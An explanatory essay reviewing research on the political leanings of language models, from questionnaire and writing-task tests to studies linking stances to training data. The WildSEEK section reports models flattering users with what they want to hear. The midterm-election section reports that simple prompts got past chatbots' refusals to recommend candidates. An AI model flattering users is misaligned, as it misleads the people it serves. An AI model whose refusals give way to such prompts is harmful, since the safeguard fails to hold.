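For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the texts with the views of American voters who had answered policy questions on a website. On 17 of them, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The voters were volunteers, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole. But the result answers part of the 2024 objection. The answer to a particular statement may well change with the format, but a left lean on environmental and social questions also appeared in realistic writing tasks, on much the same issues as in the worldview study.

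### The replies in Ceron's work

In the language study, Weeber and colleagues retrained models using the same question format as the test, so the models might have learned only how to answer questionnaires. In a small additional check, they asked the original and retrained models for short opinionated statements on four policy issues, such as privatization versus public ownership. The models trained to the left wrote the most left-leaning texts, and those trained to the right wrote the least left-leaning ones.

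The check supports the direction of the change more clearly than its size. Almost all the models still wrote left-leaning texts, including at least one that the researchers had trained toward the right. The researchers also reported the results by model, not by language, so the check doesn't show that the change in writing style spread beyond English.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) takes a larger step towards real use by studying how people look for information in general, not political leaning alone. The researchers hand-labelled 3,077 real English queries by topic and by whether the user asked for a plain fact or for analysis. They trained classifiers on these labels and ran them on more than 1.8 million prompts. On average, users sought information in 40% of prompts. Of those prompts, 37% touched a sensitive area such as health, money or religion, and 60% called for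 analysis.

Only about 2.3% of the information-seeking queries were political, so direct questions about politics, like those in the questionnaires, are a small part of what people ask. The figure excludes writing requests, the kind IssueBench covers, which the study counts separately.

Ceron and colleagues then had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answer the hand-labelled queries, and used a smaller GPT model to judge the answers. The table gives the average failure rate for four of the criteria.

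| Failure | Factual queries | Analytical queries |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance: advice without suitable warnings or referral to a professional | 7.3% | 21.3% |
| Poor handling of vulnerable users | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| US bias: assuming American laws or norms when the query names no country | 9.9% | 8.7% |
| Sycophancy: telling users what they want to hear | 7.0% | 10.3% |

The judge found only 75% of the failures that human labelers identified, so the true rates may be higher. Giving the models web search did not reliably help. The paper's text lists sycophancy among the clearest improvements from search, but its table shows the rate rising from 9.0% to 19.1%.

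Two of these failures bear on the political studies. The default American perspective resembles the language results, since in both cases a model tends to respond the same way to people in different countries. The other failure, sycophancy, can take the form of repeating a user's own preferences back to them. Questionnaires miss this because they contain no information about the user, so a model could pass every reliability test and still tell a conservative and a socialist different things. *WildSEEK* did not measure whether this happens with political views, or which side the answers took.

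### Current chatbots

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, they translated 77 IssueBench templates from English into Swedish and combined them with 107 policy proposals, mostly from voting advice applications. They collected 148,302 responses from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3 and the current ChatGPT model.

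The ChatGPT model wrote balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, but none of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as moderation. That interpretation needs caution because the parties' positions are scored from −2 to 2 with no zero, so a model that wrote neutrally about everything would appear closest to whichever party held the mildest views.

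A bigger worry is that the prompts may have asked for one side. The paper's English example of a "neutral" prompt requests an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. If the Swedish prompts read the same way, a model that wrote in favour was just following instructions. No model wrote mostly against any proposal, and the five models other than Grok on average favoured both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which have opposing aims. Grok also wrote one-sidedly in favour more often than any other model, which inflates its apparent support for conservative proposals on migration and crime. Its opposition to a third legal gender (−0.46, against an average of +0.83 for the others) is better evidence that it leans right on some issues, because there it went against the side the prompt favoured. Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet finished checking their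 automatic classifier against human judgements.

American tests have given much more partisan results. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published in the *Washington Post*, Schaul (2026) asked models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context, and OpenAI said that it could not replicate the findings. The word limit probably encourages one-sided answers, but it cannot fully explain the results because Gemini had the same limit.

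In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran another forced-choice test. It asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in the American midterm elections and told them not to hedge. GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok chose the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). These percentages exclude refusals, which made up 313 of GPT's 1,437 answers and 375 of Grok's, according to 林's article for a Taiwanese news site, *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026). When the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of 479 races.

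OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT declines to say whom to vote for. Parikh answered that simple prompts bypassed the refusals in the consumer apps and produced largely the same choices (Сизов 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*). OpenAI is right that the percentages don't describe what ordinary ChatGPT users see. They are more relevant to companies that build products on these models, where ChatGPT's safeguards may not apply.

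## Political content in training data and what should follow from it

Tests of chatbots show a model's political leanings, but not where they come from. The usual explanation is the training data. Most developers keep that data secret, so few researchers have measured how much of it is political or which side it favours.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Dmitry Nikolaev, Dominik Stammbach and Debora Nozza examined the data used to train language models. The first version, from September 2025, covered only OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The current version covers its successor, OLMo 3, and two other models, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose developers also published much of their training data.

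For OLMo 3, the researchers examined two pre-training collections, Dolma 3 and the smaller Dolmino 3. They also examined two post-training collections, one of example answers to instructions and one of preferred and rejected answers for direct preference optimization. They used one pre-training collection each for Falcon 2 (RefinedWeb) and Pythia (the Pile).

### Counting left and right

The collections are too large to read in full, so the researchers drew random samples of documents. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document as left, neutral or right. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left or right, the researchers used the left or right label. If one labelled it left and the other right, they used Gemma's label.

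In Dolma 3, this gave 18,196 left-leaning documents and 10,260 right-leaning ones, a left-to-right ratio of 1.77. All six collections leaned left, with ratios from 1.66 to 6.28. Most documents were neutral, usually because they had nothing to do with politics. Common topics included computer code, arithmetic and cancer research. Political text made up a larger share of the pre-training data than of the post-training data.

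The 2025 version reported higher ratios, from about 3 to 12, for the OLMo 2 data. The example answers had the highest ratio, with 2,863 left-leaning documents and 242 right-leaning ones. Both the collections and the labelling models have since changed, so the later, lower ratios don't show that training data have become more balanced.

To check the labels, the researchers used news articles that two experts had rated from very left to very right. Each model labelled about 70% of them correctly. But each identified only half of the left-leaning articles, compared with about 70% of the right-leaning ones, and labelled most of the left-leaning articles it missed as neutral. The test set contained 1.83 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one. Judging by the accuracy figures, Qwen's labels alone would have given a ratio of 1.20 and Gemma's 1.36. So at least on news, the models' errors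 make the left-leaning majority look smaller than it is, although combining their labels may change this.

The definition of left and right is a bigger concern. The labelling instructions equate left with "Democratic/progressive" views and right with "Republican/conservative" ones. They list "death tax" as a right-wing term and "estate tax" as a left-wing one, although "estate tax" is the legal name of the American tax. A text in favour of public health insurance, which many European conservatives support, could count as left-wing. The ratios therefore describe the data on an American scale, while the study tests models with a European questionnaire.

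The researchers also counted documents from news outlets with a known leaning. In Dolma 3, 84.6% of these came from left-leaning outlets. But their list contains 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so the left's share would be 79% if every outlet contributed the same number of documents. The count also includes only documents that the two models had already labelled left or right, so it adds little independent evidence.

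Left- and right-leaning documents mostly discuss the same subjects. In Dolma 3, they shared 16 of their 20 most common topics, including climate change, Israel and American elections. Gender equality and racism were in the top 20 only on the left, and Christianity and free markets only on the right.

### From documents to stances

A left–right ratio does not show what the documents support, so the researchers also labelled their stance on the eight policy issues from the 2024 worldview study. For each issue, they computed

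$$\text{Score}=\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

where $S$ is the number of documents that support the issue and $O$ the number that oppose it. Neutral documents don't count. The table applies the formula to the paper's counts for two of the collections.

| Issue | RefinedWeb: support / oppose | Score | The Pile: support / oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 / 217 | 0.59 | 1,061 / 313 | 0.54 |
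| Liberal society | 2,044 / 641 | 0.52 | 2,697 / 887 | 0.51 |
| Expanded welfare state | 658 / 310 | 0.36 | 971 / 447 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 / 307 | 0.21 | 792 / 559 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 / 280 | −0.09 | 459 / 533 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | 705 / 919 | −0.13 | 1,140 / 1,568 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 287 / 689 | −0.41 | 378 / 1,046 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy | 397 / 1,153 | −0.49 | 611 / 1,680 | −0.47 |

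The stance labels are reasonably good. On 200 hand-labelled documents, the two models the researchers tried had average precisions of 0.77 and 0.78, so a little over three quarters of their labels were right. Both models did worst on law and order, with a precision of 0.69.

The post-training data contain less political text, but that text is often more one-sided. OLMo 3's example answers took a significantly stronger stance than the pre-training data on five of the eight issues, and its preference data did so on three.

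The researchers then measured the models' stances with the ProbVAA questionnaire and correlated each model's eight scores with those of its training data. The average correlation was 0.88. It was already high for most base models and stayed high through the later stages of training. The exception was Pythia, whose correlation of 0.66 with the Pile was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that political leanings are already present after pre-training.

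### How much the correlation shows

Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, one per issue. With so few points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant, and one of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.46 to 0.98.

A more serious problem is that four of the issues are left-wing causes and four are right-wing ones. Any model that leans left on all eight will have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest, just as the data do. A model with a uniform lean, scoring 0.5 on every left-wing cause and −0.5 on every right-wing one, would correlate at 0.91 with RefinedWeb and 0.90 with the Pile. A correlation of 0.88 therefore shows that the model and the data lean the same way, but not that the model has absorbed the data's particular mix of views.

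The pre-training collections also resemble each other too closely to tell whether a model's stances come from its own data. The scores of any two correlate at between 0.93 and 0.997, so Falcon 2 would match the Pile almost as well as it matches RefinedWeb, regardless of which one it was trained on.

The results for base models also depend on how unreliable answers are treated. The 2024 study counted only reliable answers and got none from base models, while the training-data study averaged all the answers. If a base model's erratic answers are random, they will mostly cancel out and the average will show a weak but real political lean. If they come partly from a tendency such as choosing the first option, the average may reflect that tendency too.

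The researchers did not change any training data to see whether the model changed with it. The language study did something close to this when it trained two models on left- or right-wing manifesto statements and moved their opinions, which shows that political text can shift a model's stances after pre-training. Testing this for pre-training would mean training the same model from scratch on collections with different political content, which is far more expensive.

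### Does the lean come from pre-training or post-training?

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, asked eight models more specific questions, about 32 US Supreme Court cases on issues such as abortion and gun control. They searched five training collections for documents about each case and used one of the models, Llama-3-70B, to rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. The answers of two OLMo models correlated with Dolma, their pre-training data, at 0.57 and 0.63.

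These correlations are lower than Ceron's but in some ways more informative. They rest on 32 data points, and the OLMo models' answers did not correlate significantly with the opinions of Democratic voters on the same cases, so a general left lean is a less likely explanation. But most of the other models' answers also correlated with Dolma, including those of models from companies that don't disclose their data. Xu and colleagues found no significant link to OLMo's post-training data, but one of the two post-training collections had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases, and the other for only 10.

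A different approach avoids asking base models questions at all. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well models predict the words in parties' manifestos and speeches. Their main measure, perplexity, is

$$\text{PPL}(t)=2^{-\frac{1}{L}\log_2 P(t)}$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that the model assigns to a text $t$ of $L$ tokens (words or parts of words). If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower values mean that the model finds the text easier to predict.

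Across ten languages, the manifestos of social-democratic parties were usually the easiest to predict and those of nationalist parties the hardest. But perplexity did not rise steadily from left to right. In speeches from the European Parliament, it was lowest for the centre-left and centre-right groups (17.7 and 17.8 for the base version of Llama-3.1-70B), while the Greens (21.0) were close to the members without a group, many of them far-right (21.7). Post-training barely changed the ranking, and the perplexities of base models and their post-trained versions correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. Lerner and Yvon concluded from this that the unequal treatment of parties comes from pre-training.

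This is good evidence that pre-training makes models more familiar with some parties' language than with others', but it doesn't show that models agree with those parties. A model may predict a speech well because the speech uses standard parliamentary phrases, and still reject its proposals when asked about them. Post-training could also change a model's answers to political questions while hardly affecting how well it predicts speeches.

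In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about another kind of political preference. They gave seven base models and their post-trained versions short stories about conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted *less* justifiably, so that a tendency to choose the first answer would not be mistaken for a preference.

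The clearest case was Qwen 2.5, from China's Alibaba. Its base model was close to neutral on China, while the post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect from its maker's country. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. With only seven families, this pattern could easily be chance (p = 0.125), and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Even Qwen chose China and its opponents about equally often when it had to explain its reasoning before answering, although the probabilities behind its choices still favoured China somewhat.

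The two studies measure different things. A model's views on taxes or migration are weak evidence of whether it would think France or China was right to shoot down an aircraft, so it could get its domestic politics from pre-training and its national sympathies from post-training. The studies also define a leaning differently. Bladon and Bent measure how strong a preference is, while Ceron's correlation ignores strength. If a base model's stances were a tenth as strong as those of its post-trained version, but in the same proportions, its leaning would look near-neutral by Bladon and Bent's measure and fully formed by Ceron's. This matters because the 2025 version of the training-data study found that the OLMo 2 base model did have somewhat weaker stances on most issues.

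Both research groups acknowledge that their results don't show whether post-training creates a preference or only makes the model answer consistently enough to reveal one. Bladon and Bent recommend testing a model like OLMo, whose developers release a version from every training stage. Ceron and her colleagues have already done this for policy issues. Giving the same OLMo versions the stories about countries would show whether preferences about policies and preferences about countries appear at different stages. The evidence so far suggests that pre-training is a source of the left-wing leaning on domestic issues, but how much post-training strengthens it is still unknown.

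### From bias to stance

The 2025 version referred to political "biases" and called for ways to reduce them. One suggestion was to remove heavily political text before pre-training, as other researchers had proposed for text about biological threats. The current version refers to "stances" and doesn't call for equal amounts of left- and right-wing text.

The new term, "stance", fits Ceron's view of neutrality better than "bias". "Bias" suggests that the model departs from a correct position, but she and her colleagues hold that a fully neutral model is impossible. "Stance" means only the side a text or model takes. It also suits a study that averages all answers, because in 2024 Ceron used "bias" only for reliable preferences.

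Equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text would not solve the problem either. Somebody would first have to decide where the political middle lies, which differs between the United States and Europe. An even total can also hide large imbalances on individual issues. If a collection had only left-wing texts on the environment and an equal number of right-wing texts on migration, its ratio would be 1, but a model trained on it would get only one side of each debate. Ceron found the same weakness in overall distances between parties.

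In the 2025 version, she and her colleagues suggested instead that policymakers could require developers to describe their pre-training sources in more detail and explain how they selected them. Choices about what to keep affect what a model learns, and outsiders cannot question choices they don't know about. Outsiders could also use this information, since labelling 100,000 documents took the researchers about a day on a single graphics processor.

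In her thesis, Ceron compares chatbots to search engines and news feeds, which also act as "information filters" by selecting a small part of what is available. A slant in that selection may be visible only across many answers. She therefore wants researchers to study everyday tasks such as summarising, as well as what models say about politics, because a model might keep one side's arguments in a summary and drop the other's.

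She proposes two ways to be open with users. A model could present several political views and label each one, at least when the user asks for political arguments. This exposes people to the whole range of opinion, but it gives them more to read and may put them off. Alternatively, a model could have a particular leaning and disclose it to users. Its answers would be shorter, but people might choose models they already agree with and rarely see other views.

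The strongest objection to relying on documentation is that it describes what went into a model rather than how the model behaves. Bladon and Bent do not discuss Ceron's proposal, but their results illustrate the problem, since a complete list of Qwen's pre-training sources would not have shown that its post-trained version favours China. Bladon and Bent ask developers to disclose their post-training goals and procedures as well. Even that might not be enough, because training a model to be helpful or harmless could shift its politics by accident, and developers would then have no political aim to disclose.

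Other researchers want more than disclosure. Xu and colleagues recommend standard "datasheets" that list a dataset's sources, filters and known biases, and independent audits required by law. Lerner and Yvon call for fairer pre-training, other alignment methods, or rethinking how people use these models in sensitive settings.

Documentation is still useful despite this objection. Without public data, Ceron and her colleagues could not have compared models with their training data, and testing a model's answers cannot explain where its leanings come from. But her other proposal, telling users which way a model leans, depends on testing the finished model. A developer who knew only that a model's training data contained 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one could not tell users what the model would say about migration.
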